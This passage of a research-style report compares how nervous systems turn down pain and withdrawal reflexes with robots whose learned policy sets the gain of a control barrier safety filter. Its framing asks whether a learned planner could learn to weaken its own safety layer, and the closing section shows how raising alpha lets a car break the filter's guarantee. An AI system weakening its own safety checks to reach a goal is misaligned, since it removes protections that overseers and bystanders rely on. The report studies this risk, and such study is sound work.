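The pathway starts in parts of the cortex (the prefrontal areas, the anterior cingulate and the insula), in the amygdala, which is central to fear, and in several nuclei of the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and much of the body's response to stress. These regions send fibres to the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain, which projects to the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), a small area low in the brainstem. Some of the higher regions also project directly to the RVM. From there, fibres run down to the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord where nociceptive fibres from the skin end.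 Chen and Heinricher define the RVM as the area where an electric current of 10 microamperes or less strongly suppresses responses to harmful stimuli.

The link between the periaqueductal gray and the RVM seems to work by releasing a brake. Some cells in the periaqueductal gray use the transmitter GABA to hold back the neurons that project to the RVM. The usual hypothesis is that opioids, including the body's own β-endorphin, silence these GABA cells and so free the projecting neurons to fire. Du, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Contributions of Mu-Opioid Receptors on Glutamatergic and GABAergic Neurons to Analgesia*, tested this by deleting the mu-opioid receptor, the main target of β-endorphin, from the GABA neurons of mice. A three-minute swim normally makes mice less sensitive to heat and raises the activity of the projecting neurons. Without the receptor, the analgesia was much weaker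 and the rise in activity disappeared. (The deletion also affected GABA neurons elsewhere in the brain, so it doesn't prove that the brake sits in the periaqueductal gray.)

The dorsal horn drives the withdrawal reflex and also passes the nociceptive signal up to the brain, and the RVM influences both. When the brain turns down the dorsal horn, the reflex gets weaker and the higher levels also receive less evidence of damage. By contrast, an engineer who lowers the gain of a robot's emergency stop usually leaves the sensor reading unchanged, so the planner can still use it.

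The RVM is the best-studied route out of the brain for these signals, but there are others. *The Role of The Rostral Ventromedial Medulla in Stress Responses* (Pagliusi and Gomes, 2023) describes an experiment in which a drug injected into the central amygdala reduced nociceptive responses even after researchers had inactivated the RVM. The effect disappeared when a second drug blocked one type of adrenaline receptor in the spinal cord.

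### ON-cells and OFF-cells

The RVM contains OFF-cells, which inhibit nociception in the dorsal horn, and ON-cells, which facilitate it. When a harmful stimulus arrives, the OFF-cells stop firing a few hundred milliseconds before the animal pulls away. The ON-cells then fire a burst, and the withdrawal follows immediately. A third group, the NEUTRAL-cells, does not respond to harmful stimuli, and its function is unknown.

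These cells correspond fairly well to the threshold and gain of an artificial detector. According to Chen and Heinricher, the stimulus level at which the OFF-cells pause correlates with the level at which the animal withdraws, and the size of the ON-cell burst correlates with the size of the movement. Results from direct interventions are consistent with these correlations. Activating ON-cells alone is enough to make an animal more sensitive. Drugs that prevent the OFF-cells from pausing, such as morphine-like drugs acting on the mu-opioid receptor, can suppress the response to a harmful stimulus altogether, even though the sensory fibres, the muscles and the reflex circuit between them still work.

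In an uninjured animal at rest, the two populations alternate, one active while the other is silent. The threshold for responding to a given stimulus therefore shifts slightly from moment to moment, and is lower when the ON-cells are active. Stress, illness or drugs can hold the system in one state for much longer. When experimenters force both populations to fire together, the OFF-cells' effect dominates and responses fall.

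The ON-cells do not seem to silence the OFF-cells, because the ON-cell burst almost always begins after the OFF-cell pause has started, and inactivating the ON-cells leaves the pause unchanged. Chen and Heinricher conclude that input from outside the RVM triggers both the burst and the pause. Other parts of the nervous system, along with the harmful stimulus itself, determine the setting that the RVM applies.

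### Timing a reflex

The tail-flick test is a standard way to measure such a setting. Du and colleagues held each mouse loosely in a restrainer, shone a hot beam on its tail and timed how long it took to flick the tail away. They set the beam so that an unstressed mouse took two to four seconds, and switched it off after ten seconds to avoid burning the skin. The tail keeps warming under the beam, so a later flick means the reflex needed more heat to set it off.

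To compare mice with different starting points, they expressed the change as a share of the largest change the test allows:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{t_{\text{after}} - t_{\text{before}}}{10 - t_{\text{before}}} \times 100\%$$

A mouse that goes from 2 seconds to 4 scores 25%, and one that never flicks before the cutoff scores 100%.

The stressor was a forced swim in water at 32 °C. Swimming for a minute and a half had no detectable effect on the reflex, but swimming for three or six minutes delayed it. A drug that blocks mu-opioid receptors removed most of the effect of the three-minute swim but made no difference after six minutes, so longer stress must act through another mechanism.

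β-endorphin in the blood rose after all three swims, including the one that did not change the reflex. The explanation seems to be that the opioid acts on two sets of neurons with opposite results. Its effect on GABA neurons weakens the reflex and its effect on excitatory neurons counteracts this. When the researchers deleted the receptor from the excitatory neurons, the short swim produced analgesia too. Measuring only the reflex, one would have concluded that the short swim left the control system alone.

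### Restraint, the septum and the medulla

In *A septo-hypothalamic-medullary circuit directs stress-induced analgesia*, Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) traced a pathway in mice from the forebrain to the RVM. Inhibitory neurons in the lateral septum, a forebrain region involved in stress and anxiety, connect to excitatory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus. These connect to RVM neurons that project to the spinal cord. They propose that stress activates the septal neurons, which inhibit the hypothalamic neurons. The hypothalamic neurons then stop driving RVM cells that would otherwise facilitate the reflex.

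The researchers stressed each mouse by keeping it in a ventilated tube for an hour. This restraint raised the tail-flick latency from 2.08 to 3.90 seconds in mice with a working septum. It had no significant effect in mice whose septal neurons made a toxin that stopped them from releasing transmitter. The researchers also controlled some neurons with light and gave others artificial receptors that let an injected drug activate or silence them.

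| Intervention | Latency without it (s) | Latency with it (s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of restraint | 2.08 | 3.90 | +88% |
| Restraint, septal neurons silenced | – | – | Not significant |
| Septal neurons activated by a drug | 2.28 | 2.80 | +23% |
| RVM neurons activated by a drug | 3.22 | 2.69 | −16% |
| RVM neurons silenced by a drug | 2.40 | 3.38 | +41% |
| RVM neurons silenced by light | 2.48 | 3.00 | +21% |

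The directions of the effects fit the proposal, but their sizes are less certain, because each group had only seven or eight mice and the baseline latency varied from 2.08 to 3.22 seconds between groups. In a second group of normal mice, restraint raised the latency only from 2.38 to 3.00 seconds, about a third of the increase in the first group. Restraint also weakened responses in a hot-plate test. Restrained mice licked their paws 4.6 times on average, against 8.6 for unrestrained mice, and started after 24 seconds instead of 14.

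Shah and colleagues also recorded the neurons' activity through optical fibres. The septal neurons fired while a mouse struggled against the tube, but not when it moved around its home cage or stood on a plate at 52 °C. The RVM neurons' activity fell during struggles and rose just before the mouse licked a paw or flicked its tail. On a slowly warming plate, they became active only at harmful temperatures. ON-cells behave this way, and Shah and colleagues think the RVM neurons are probably ON-cells.

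The evidence for the hypothalamic link in the middle is weaker. Those neurons fired for the first one to three seconds of a struggle, while the septal neurons could stay active for up to ten. The researchers take the early drop as a sign that the septum was inhibiting them. Permanently silencing the hypothalamic neurons abolished the effect of restraint. If restraint works by quieting these neurons, silencing them should have produced analgesia by itself, so restraint would add nothing. That may be what happened, but restraint would also have had no effect if the analgesia required the neurons to be active. Activating them roughly doubled the number of licks on the hot plate, as the proposal predicts. The paper's text also reports a faster tail flick, though the latencies in its figure legend rise from 2.97 to 4.12 seconds.

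This analgesia builds up and fades gradually. It appeared only after about an hour of restraint, or about half an hour of artificially activating the septal neurons, and lasted up to 30 minutes. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, prevented the analgesia caused by activating these neurons.

The heat in these tests was no less harmful to a stressed mouse. Section one's check was whether the real danger fell along with the response, and for the tail it clearly did not. The result is less clear for the whole animal, because a mouse held in a tube may be facing a danger worse than a burn. Turning down the response allows more damage to the tail but leaves more attention for escape. Whether that helps the animal overall depends on how likely it is to get away.

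### Hunger spares the acute response

Stress weakens the response to acute pain from heat on the skin, but hunger has a different effect. In 2018 Amber Alhadeff, Nicholas Betley and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a study of mice that had gone 24 hours without food. *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain*, in Neuroscience News, reports that these mice reacted to acute pain as well-fed mice did, but reacted much less to inflammatory pain, the longer-lasting kind that follows an injury. They behaved as though they had received an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

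The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible. Hunger activates a group of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, after a protein they make. Artificially activating them suppressed inflammatory pain in the same selective way. AgRP neurons project to many parts of the brain, so the team stimulated them one target at a time. The ones that suppressed this pain project to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay that receives much of the nociceptive signal from the spinal cord. There are only about 300 of these neurons, according to Penn Arts and Sciences' *Being Hungry Shuts Off Perception of Chronic Pain*. They act through a signalling molecule called neuropeptide Y. When the researchers blocked its receptors, hungry mice showed inflammatory pain again.

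Hunger affected more than movement. Well-fed mice avoided a place where they had experienced inflammatory pain, but hungry mice did not. An animal may therefore also learn less about what to avoid when its pain signals are suppressed, though this test can't distinguish weaker learning from a greater willingness to tolerate the place.

A second study from Betley's laboratory, published by Nitsan Goldstein and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, found that hunger is one of several needs with this effect. Penn Today reports that thirst and fear also reduce lasting pain, and that hunger, thirst and fear all act on the same parabrachial neurons, which carry the Y1 receptor for neuropeptide Y. After an injury, these neurons kept firing steadily even when the outward signs of pain had faded. *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior*, an earlier version of the work, adds that neuropeptide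 Y reaches the neurons from several sources and that their activity predicted how the animals coped with the injury. The University of Pittsburgh, whose researchers took part, describes the neurons as a hub through which urgent needs can override pain. They belong to several types of parabrachial cell and do not form a neat cluster.

Other work on the parabrachial nucleus also distinguishes lasting pain from the immediate response. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, cites an experiment in which inactivating the parabrachial neurons that project to the central amygdala relieved pain after injury without affecting baseline nociception. *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* (2026) identifies another group of these neurons that barely responds to heat in healthy mice but responds strongly after inflammation or nerve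 damage. Shah and colleagues also silenced the parabrachial neurons that receive input from the lateral hypothalamus, and neither the tail-flick nor the hot-plate response changed.

Only particular cells in the parabrachial nucleus show this selectivity. The same 2025 review describes parabrachial connections that drive escape from harmful stimuli, and the nucleus also relays nociceptive signals to the ON- and OFF-cells. A drug or lesion that silenced the whole nucleus could well affect the acute response too.

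Hunger thus leaves the fast reflex at full strength and turns down a slower signal that would keep the animal resting when it needs to look for food. A comparable robot could mute a persistent damage signal to finish an urgent job, but could not weaken its emergency stop. The analogy is limited because acute and lasting pain differ in more than speed. Reacting to a burn can keep it from getting worse, whereas an inflamed paw has already suffered most of its damage. Ignoring the inflammation slows the mouse's healing but does less harm than ignoring a burn would.

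Pain can also suppress hunger. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (2021), Phua, Tan and colleagues activated nociceptive neurons that run from the parabrachial nucleus to the lateral hypothalamus in mice. The mice ate less often and were less willing to work for food. Because hunger can suppress pain too, neither has permanent control over the other.

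It is unclear whether hunger also reduces nociception through the RVM. Nobody had investigated this when Chen and Heinricher wrote their review. Eating reduces nociception too, and there the RVM is involved. Animals of several species respond less to harmful stimuli while they feed. ON-cells become less active and OFF-cells more active, and blocking the RVM removes the effect. It is uncertain how far this applies to people. Sugar reportedly eases pain in infants, but in one study a sweet drink did not reduce pain in adults.

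### Stress can also make the reflex more sensitive

The pathway that turns nociception down can also turn it up, and in some circumstances it does so by default. A harmful stimulus makes the OFF-cells pause and the ON-cells fire, which lowers the threshold for responding to another stimulus for seconds or minutes afterwards. This is useful in a dangerous place, where one injury is a reason to expect another.

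Mild stress, such as a puff of air to a rodent's face, also makes the animal more sensitive to harmful stimuli, whereas intense fear makes it less sensitive. The two involve different pathways. Intense fear acts through the basolateral amygdala and engages the OFF-cells. Stimulating the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which contributes to many ordinary stress responses, activates the ON-cells and produces hyperalgesia. Blocking the ON-cells prevents this hyperalgesia.

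Stress that lasts for days also raises sensitivity to pain. Pagliusi and Gomes describe experiments in which rodents developed lasting hyperalgesia after ten days of defeats by other animals, and reacted even to touch that would not normally hurt. Part of the cause is cholecystokinin, a signalling molecule that activates ON-cells and counteracts opioids. Injecting the RVM of rats with a drug that blocks cholecystokinin receptors reduced the hyperalgesia. Shah and colleagues found that activating the septum relieves pain, while another group, working on chronic stress, had found that it promotes pain. The duration of stress may explain this conflict, though perhaps not fully, because the two groups also targeted slightly different parts of the septum.

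Stress can therefore weaken or strengthen the reflex, so knowing only that an animal is stressed isn't enough to predict which way its reflex has changed. In the swim experiment, a minute and a half of swimming had no effect and three minutes produced analgesia, but mild or prolonged stress of other kinds increases sensitivity.

During prolonged injury, facilitation and inhibition can both be present. Chen and Heinricher describe how the balance changes after researchers inject an irritant into a rat's paw. For the first few hours, ON-cells dominate, and blocking the RVM reverses the hyperalgesia. Days later, ON-cells and OFF-cells alternate almost normally again, though they still respond too strongly when something touches the paw. Blocking the RVM then no longer helps and can make the hyperalgesia worse, because the RVM's net effect is now to reduce sensitivity.

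A nerve-injury experiment gave a similar result. Some animals became hypersensitive to touch and others did not. Inactivating the RVM relieved the first group and made the second hypersensitive. The animals that had seemed unaffected also had an abnormally sensitive nociceptive system, but inhibition from the brain was masking it. Opioid blockers likewise brought hypersensitivity back in animals that appeared to have recovered from an injury. A normal-looking response can therefore mean either that the problem has gone or that two abnormal settings are cancelling out, and only an intervention, such as removing the inhibition, can show which.

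### What turns the dial

These experiments settle the report's question about ability, at least for mammals. Higher levels of the nervous system can weaken a protective reflex by changing its threshold and gain while the reflex circuit remains intact, and they do this in ordinary life. The incentive has a different origin from the one in the delivery robot's case. A hungry mouse doesn't need to learn that muting its pain makes foraging easier, because natural selection favoured ancestors whose pain was muted when their energy reserves were low. The wiring presumably works the first time a mouse goes hungry.

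The triggers support this reading. Lack of food activates the AgRP neurons, and a failed attempt to escape activates the septal ones. In older experiments that Shah and colleagues cite, rats given mild shocks developed analgesia only if they could not leave the chamber. Withdrawing is most useful when the animal has somewhere to go, so it would make sense for the response to weaken when it doesn't. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the rats developed analgesia because inescapable shocks are more stressful.

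None of these experiments rewarded an animal for reducing its own reflex. A mouse might in principle learn to exploit the septal pathway, since struggling activates it and a mouse can choose to struggle. Shah and colleagues did not test for this, and escape is a more obvious reason for a mouse in a tube to struggle. Other experiments have tested the question more directly by rewarding animals and people for smaller reflexes.

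Factors other than need also affect these circuits. Brain imaging in people links the RVM to attention and to placebo treatments, which can relieve pain because the patient expects them to. Imaging shows that the region takes part but not how, because ON-cells and OFF-cells are mixed together in the same small area and imaging cannot tell them apart. Expectations come at least partly from experience, so if they can change the setting, learning can influence a control that evolved for emergencies.

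## Animals and people trained to shrink their own reflexes

Rats can learn to weaken one of their own spinal reflexes when a weaker reflex earns them food. This is operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat whatever brings a reward, much as a planner does in training. *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* (Thompson and Wolpaw, 2014) reviews the first 35 years of this research, which began in 1978.

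### A reflex the experimenter can trigger

The animals and people were trained to shrink the stretch reflex, which a doctor tests by tapping below the knee. A sudden stretch excites sensors in the muscle. Their nerve fibres connect directly to motor neurons in the spinal cord, so the muscle contracts with almost no time for the brain to intervene. In older experiments, researchers told people either to resist a sudden push on a limb or to give way to it. The instruction strongly changed the later parts of the muscle's response, but had little or no effect on the earliest part, which is the spinal reflex.

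Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues suspected that the brain might change a reflex by influencing it steadily for weeks, even though a momentary intention had failed to. They first rewarded monkeys according to the size of a stretch reflex in the biceps. The reflex changed substantially in the rewarded direction in 10 of 11 monkeys, over days and weeks.

Later experiments replaced the stretch with a small electric pulse to a nerve in the leg. The pulse triggers a muscle response through the spinal cord called the H-reflex, the counterpart of the stretch reflex. It bypasses the muscle's stretch sensors, which is useful because the brain can adjust how sensitive they are. A smaller stretch reflex might therefore mean only that the spinal cord had received a weaker signal.

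### Fifty days of food pellets

In the rat version, electrodes record from the soleus, a calf muscle, while the rat moves freely about its cage. The equipment runs day and night. Whenever the muscle's activity has stayed within a set range for about two and a half seconds, a cuff around the nerve delivers a pulse. For the first ten days, the experimenters only measure the reflex. For the next fifty, the rat gets a food pellet each time its reflex is smaller than a criterion size. (Other rats get pellets for larger reflexes.) A rat completes 2,000 to 6,000 trials a day, or 100,000 to 300,000 in all. The experimenters set the criterion so that the rat earns 500 to 1,000 pellets a day, enough to feed it.

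Thompson and Wolpaw count a rat as successful if its reflex changes by at least 20% in the rewarded direction, and 75 to 80% of rats manage this. In the others, the reflex stays within 20% of its original size. Animals that learn to reduce the reflex gradually shrink it to about 55% of its original size. If the experimenters then start rewarding larger reflexes, it grows back just as gradually.

A rat might have found easier ways to earn the pellets, such as relaxing the muscle before each pulse, so the protocol delivers a pulse only when muscle activity is in the set range. The pulse also makes the muscle twitch directly, without involving the spinal cord. The size of this twitch stayed constant throughout training, which indicates that the nerve was getting the same stimulus throughout. These controls largely prevent the rat from earning more pellets by changing the context, so it has to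 change the reflex's threshold or gain.

### Where the change is stored

After a rat or monkey has learned to shrink the reflex, its motor neurons need a stronger input before they fire, and signals from the sensory fibres affect them slightly less. Thompson and Wolpaw attribute most of the reduction to these two changes. The motor neurons also have many more inhibitory connections that release GABA.

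The spinal cord cannot learn to shrink a reflex without the brain. Wolpaw (2018), in *The negotiated equilibrium model of spinal cord function*, reports that the reflex did not shrink when researchers cut the corticospinal tract (the main pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord) before training. When they cut it after training, the learned reduction disappeared over 5 to 10 days. Cutting the other major descending tracts did not prevent the learning.

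The cerebellum is also necessary. When researchers destroyed its main output nuclei after training, part of the reduction disappeared at once and the rest after about 40 days. None of these lesions has a lasting effect on the reflex in untrained rats. Wolpaw concludes that the cerebellum maintains a change in the cortex, which maintains the change in the spinal cord through the corticospinal tract.

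An experiment on monkeys complicates this account. Researchers trained the animals to shrink the reflex in one leg, then anaesthetised them and severed the spinal cord from the brain. The reflex was still smaller in the trained leg than in the other, so the cord had changed. But the reflexes in both legs were larger than those of untrained monkeys after the same operation. Training had evidently altered both sides of the cord, and the brain had been causing part of the reduction while the animal was awake. A recording from the trained leg of an awake monkey would have shown only that the reflex was smaller.

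The spinal cord keeps part of the change for days, so removing the influence that produced it does not immediately restore the original reflex. A robot whose safety layer learns from its planner's commands could have the same problem. If engineers replaced the planner, the safety layer might still behave as it had learned to under the old one.

### Why the rats don't limp

The soleus reflex also contributes to walking, but normal rats that have halved it in one leg do not limp. The ankle on the trained side moves differently, but the hip compensates, and the steps and hip height stay symmetrical. The reflex of a thigh muscle usually changes in the opposite direction to the soleus reflex, which presumably helps.

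Wolpaw explains this as a "negotiated equilibrium". Many behaviours use the same spinal neurons, so learning a new behaviour disturbs old ones. Each behaviour has a few key features that make it satisfactory, such as symmetrical steps in walking. Whenever the behaviour occurs, errors in those features cause changes in the nervous system that reduce the errors. Because every behaviour is corrected this way, the shared neurons settle into a state that serves all the behaviours reasonably well. Nothing in the model oversees the whole process. In *Heksor*, Wolpaw and Kamesar (2022) compare this state to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. They say the mechanisms of the negotiation have yet to be defined.

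If errors drive the compensation, as in the model, an animal whose brain cannot sense the errors should not compensate. Researchers tested this in rats by cutting the tracts that carry most of the information about leg position and movement up to the brain. The cuts alone did not make the rats' walking asymmetric. But when the same rats learned to change the soleus reflex, they limped and walked with a tilt.

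Wolpaw and Kamesar also treat the withdrawal reflex as a behaviour of this kind, whose one key feature is how quickly it gets the finger off the stove. Their model therefore implies that the nervous system would resist learning that slowed the withdrawal. But the correction works through errors, which arise only when the behaviour occurs, and a rat takes many steps a day but seldom burns itself. If the model is right, the nervous system should protect frequent behaviours such as walking much better than a reflex the animal rarely needs. The same would apply to a robot that repaired its safety layer only by learning from its mistakes, since a good robot has few emergencies.

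### The same training in people

People can learn to shrink the H-reflex too. They stand in front of a screen while electrodes on the skin deliver the pulses and record from the calf. A bar turns green if the reflex was below the criterion and red if it was above. After 24 sessions of 225 trials each, about 80% of people succeed, and their reflex falls to 69% of its original size on average. They do only 3 to 5% as many trials as the animals. The reduction persisted in follow-up sessions over the next three months.

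The purpose of this work is mostly medical. After a spinal cord injury, overactive reflexes can make walking stiff and slow. Wolpaw describes patients who learned through training to reduce an overactive soleus reflex and afterwards walked faster and more symmetrically.

In *Self-modulation of rectus femoris reflex excitability in humans*, Kim, Akbas and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a muscle at the front of the thigh that can stop the knee from bending properly after a stroke. Five healthy people and two stroke patients completed six baseline sessions and 24 training sessions. The researchers paid them according to how often the reflex fell below a threshold, and reset the threshold for each run using the results of the previous one, so it dropped as the reflex shrank.

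All seven people reduced the reflex, by 44% on average. Each training session began with 20 trials without feedback, in which the drop was 21%. About half of the reduction therefore seems to have depended on what people were doing during the feedback trials, and the rest to have been a change in their ordinary reflex. The reflexes of two neighbouring thigh muscles also fell, by 49% and 37%, although nobody had received feedback about them. Some of this may be an artefact, because electrodes on one muscle can pick up activity from the next. Still, it suggests that rewarding people for weakening one reflex can weaken others that share its nerve.

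The study had no untrained comparison group, though the reflex did not drift downwards during the baseline sessions. All seven participants succeeded, but so small a group is only weak evidence of how often the training works. Kim and colleagues mention another study of stroke patients in which half did not respond to training of the soleus reflex.

### Watching a withdrawal reflex

The withdrawal reflex is a better counterpart to a safety layer than the stretch reflex, which responds to the lengthening of a muscle whether or not anything harmful is happening. *Learned Control Over Spinal Nociception* (Krafft, 2017) brings together three studies in which Ruth Ruscheweyh and colleagues trained people to suppress the withdrawal reflex. They measured its main component, the RIII reflex, a contraction of a hamstring muscle about a tenth of a second after a painful shock to a nerve at the ankle.

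Participants sat in a reclining chair and received a shock every 6 to 12 seconds. After each shock, a new bar on a screen showed the size of the reflex. For two minutes of each eight-minute run, a green arrow cued them to shrink the bars by mental effort alone. The researchers suggested recalling pleasant experiences, making plans, doing mental arithmetic or ignoring the pain, and encouraged people to keep using whatever worked. Training took three sessions on separate days.

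The figures below show the size of the reflex during these two minutes as a percentage of its size just before them, for each of the three studies. The first study's figures come from its last session, and the others are averages over all three sessions.

| Study | Participants | Feedback | Reflex (% of baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback or none | 15 healthy | None | 90 |
| Feedback or none | 15 healthy | True, regular shocks | 72 |
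| Feedback or none | 15 healthy | True, irregular shocks | 66 |
| True or sham | 15 healthy | Sham | No significant drop |
| True or sham | 15 healthy | True | 79 |
| True or sham | 15 healthy, with relaxation training | True | 70 |
| Back pain | 15 healthy | True | 76 |
| Back pain | 18 patients | True | 82 |
| Back pain | 15 patients | Sham | 89 |

In the first study, feedback helped, and people improved from one session to the next. The comparison is not quite fair, because the group without feedback was told to reduce the pain, while the others were told to reduce the reflex. Most people relied on vividly imagining something pleasant or on relaxation techniques. The few who tried to ignore the pain barely changed the reflex, but people chose their own methods, so this does not prove that one method is better than another.

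The suppression lasted only while people were making the effort, and the reflex returned to its earlier size in the two minutes afterwards. It was also about as large at the start of runs in the third session as it had been in the first. This differs from H-reflex conditioning, which leaves the reflex smaller. People seem to have learned to reduce the withdrawal reflex when they wanted to, without changing its normal size.

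Trained people could still shrink the reflex months later. In *Learned control over spinal nociception*, Bäumler, Feller and colleagues (2017) retested 18 people after four months and 8 after eight months. At four months, the participants reduced the reflex to 50% of baseline with feedback and 53% without it, compared with 52% in their last training session. At eight months, the figures were 64% and 68%, compared with 56% at the end of training. The retests included only people who had completed the training successfully, so the results don't show how common the skill is.

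### Less alarm, or only less movement?

A muscle contraction can shrink even if just as much of the nociceptive signal reaches the brain, so the study with sham feedback also recorded the brain's electrical response to each shock. Painful shocks enlarge the part of this response between 100 and 150 milliseconds after the shock. That part shrank along with the reflex in the groups with true feedback, but not in the sham group. This suggests that people learned to use the descending pathways, which can reduce both responses.

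People might also have learned to make their motor neurons less excitable, as the rats did. The researchers tested this in 13 successful learners by stimulating a motor nerve at the ankle and measuring the signal returning from the spinal cord. The signal did not change during suppression. But they measured it in a foot muscle, and the reflex was in the thigh, so the test examined different motor neurons from those that produce the reflex.

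Pain ratings fit the explanation less well. They fell by roughly the same amount with and without feedback in the first study, and they fell in the sham group in the second. People may have felt less pain because they expected to or because they were distracted, whether or not their reflexes shrank.

Graeff, Ruscheweyh and Flanagin (2023), in *Longitudinal changes in human supraspinal processing after RIII-feedback training*, scanned the brains of 30 healthy people before and after the same kind of training. While people used their strategy and waited for a shock, activity rose in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, the insula, the thalamus and the hypothalamus. After training, the shock itself produced a smaller response in the brainstem, the thalamus, the insula and part of the prefrontal cortex. Graeff and colleagues interpret this as stronger inhibition from the brain and less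 nociception in the spinal cord. However, everyone received the training, so getting used to the shocks and the scanner could explain part of the change. The instructions also differed between scans, because people imagined a safe and happy place in the first and used the strategy they had developed in the second.

### When false feedback works too

The back-pain study is the weakest evidence that people learn from the feedback itself. Patients in the sham group saw a recording of somebody else's successful training and believed it was their own. Their reflex still fell to 89% of baseline, a statistically significant drop. Patients with true feedback reached 82%, but the two patient groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). The suppression also grew from session to session, and this growth did not clearly depend on the group. The sham patients did differ significantly from the healthy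 participants, who reached 76%, but those two groups differed in health as well as in feedback.

The suppression could still have been real. Patients in the sham group used the same kinds of mental strategy as everyone else, and relaxing or recalling a pleasant experience can reduce the reflex without any feedback. Many of them may also have had practice, since 11 of the 15 had already attended a five-week pain treatment programme, as had 9 of the 18 with true feedback. It remains uncertain whether information about the reflex taught the patients anything. This is the important question for a planner that learns by trial and error, because it would have to learn from its reward which behaviour weakens the layer.

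The evidence from healthy people is better. Those given true feedback suppressed the reflex significantly more than those given sham feedback. Krafft's thesis cites an experiment by another group that found no advantage for true feedback, but that experiment used only one session, and in Ruscheweyh and colleagues' first study the advantage appeared only from the second session onwards.

In all of these studies, suppressing the reflex was safe. The shocks were painful (rated about 3 out of 10) but did no damage, and people knew that they could not escape them by moving the leg. These studies don't show whether anyone could learn to hold back the reflex, or would want to, when it was protecting them from a burn.

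### A tone that changed the pain but not the reflex

Learning can also work through association. In *Beep Tones Attenuate Pain following Pavlovian Conditioning*, Scheuren, Anton and colleagues (2014) relied on the fact that pain in one part of the body can reduce pain in another. When their 32 participants held a hand in ice water, shocks to the foot hurt less and the RIII reflex became smaller. For 16 of them, the same telephone tone always accompanied the ice water. After six pairings, the researchers played the tone without the water.

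The tone alone lowered pain ratings and reduced activity in the muscle used for frowning, but it had no detectable effect on the RIII reflex. The ice water had reduced the reflex, so the measurement could detect at least a large effect. However, the training consisted of only six pairings in a single session, and a longer experiment might have given a different result. The finding is a reason not to treat lower pain ratings as evidence of a weaker reflex. It also suggests that a cue associated with relief does not easily come to weaken the reflex, at least compared with weeks of reward for weakening it.

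### Paying for the reflex or for the task

These experiments show that animals and people can learn to control a reflex while its circuit stays intact. The evidence is strongest for the stretch reflex and weaker for the withdrawal reflex. But the experimenters made the problem much easier than it would be for a planner. They rewarded rats only for a small reflex, and gave the pellet immediately after it. People saw the size of their reflex on a screen within seconds. The delivery robot's planner benefits from a low gain only through the shortcut, and it would have to discover that connection on its own.

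Ballet may provide an example of such an indirect reward. Wolpaw cites a comparison in which professional dancers had much smaller soleus H-reflexes than runners, swimmers and cyclists, with sedentary people in between. Ballet requires dancers to tense opposing muscles at the same time, and Wolpaw thinks weaker reflexes probably help with this. If so, years of practice may have weakened the reflex because a weaker one made dancing easier, even though nobody rewarded the dancers for the size of the reflex itself. The comparison alone cannot establish this, because people born with weak reflexes may be more likely to become dancers.

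## Robots whose safety gain is set by a learned policy

The rats learned to weaken a reflex through weeks of trial and error. Some recent robots are designed to be able to weaken their safety layer from the start. Their engineers let a learned policy set the layer's gain while the robot moves, because no single setting suits every place. It is less clear what keeps the policy from weakening the layer too much, and whether anyone has checked.

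### How a control barrier filter works

The safety layer in most of these robots is a control barrier filter. It relies on a control barrier function $h$, a number computed from the robot's state that is zero or more where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. The simplest example is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter lets $h$ fall, but no faster than alpha times its current value:

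$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 10, $h$ may fall at most 5 per second. Once $h$ drops to 1, it may fall at most 0.5 per second. The robot therefore has to approach danger more and more slowly. If it obeys this rule, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

To enforce the rule, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. Given the command $u_{\text{task}}$ that the task controller proposes, it finds

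$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is the robot's state. In other words, it projects each proposal that breaks the rule onto the nearest command that obeys it.

Alpha is the gain of this filter, but a policy weakens the filter by raising alpha, because a larger alpha allows a faster approach.

### A car, a wall and weak brakes

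Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and its brakes can decelerate it at no more than 5 m/s². If $h$ is the distance $d$ to the wall, it shrinks at the car's speed $v$, so the rule becomes $v \le \alpha d$. This is a speed limit that drops as the car approaches the wall.

The car's stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ is its braking limit. At an alpha of 0.5, the car may drive at 5 m/s and needs 2.5 m to stop. At an alpha of 2, it may drive at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 17 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The car obeys the rule at the start in both cases, but it can keep obeying it only when alpha is 0.5.

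To see why, suppose the car drives exactly at the limit, $v = \alpha d$. The distance shrinks at rate $v$, so the limit itself drops at rate $\alpha v$, which equals $\alpha^2 d$. The car has to slow down at least that fast, and it can do so only if

$$\alpha^2 d \le b.$$

At an alpha of 0.5 this takes 2.5 m/s² of braking, half of the car's maximum. At an alpha of 2 it takes 40 m/s². The highest alpha the car can sustain from 10 m is $\sqrt{5/10}$, or about 0.71. Since $d$ shrinks, a car that meets the condition at the start will meet it all the way to the wall, provided alpha doesn't change.

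The car can break the rule without crashing. At an alpha of 0.9, it may drive at 9 m/s and would need to brake at 8.1 m/s² to stay within the limit. That is harder than it can brake, so it breaks the rule at once. If it brakes as hard as it can, it still stops in 8.1 m. From 10 m, a crash becomes unavoidable only when alpha is above 1.

The right alpha depends on where the car is. At 1.25 m from the wall, an alpha of 2 allows a speed of 2.5 m/s, and staying within the limit takes the car's maximum braking of 5 m/s². So a policy that raises alpha as the car slowly approaches the wall may be setting it correctly. But lowering alpha too late doesn't make up for having set it too high earlier. If the car is doing 20 m/s at 10 m from the wall and the policy cuts alpha to 0.5, the speed limit falls to 5 m/s immediately, but the car still needs 40 m to stop.

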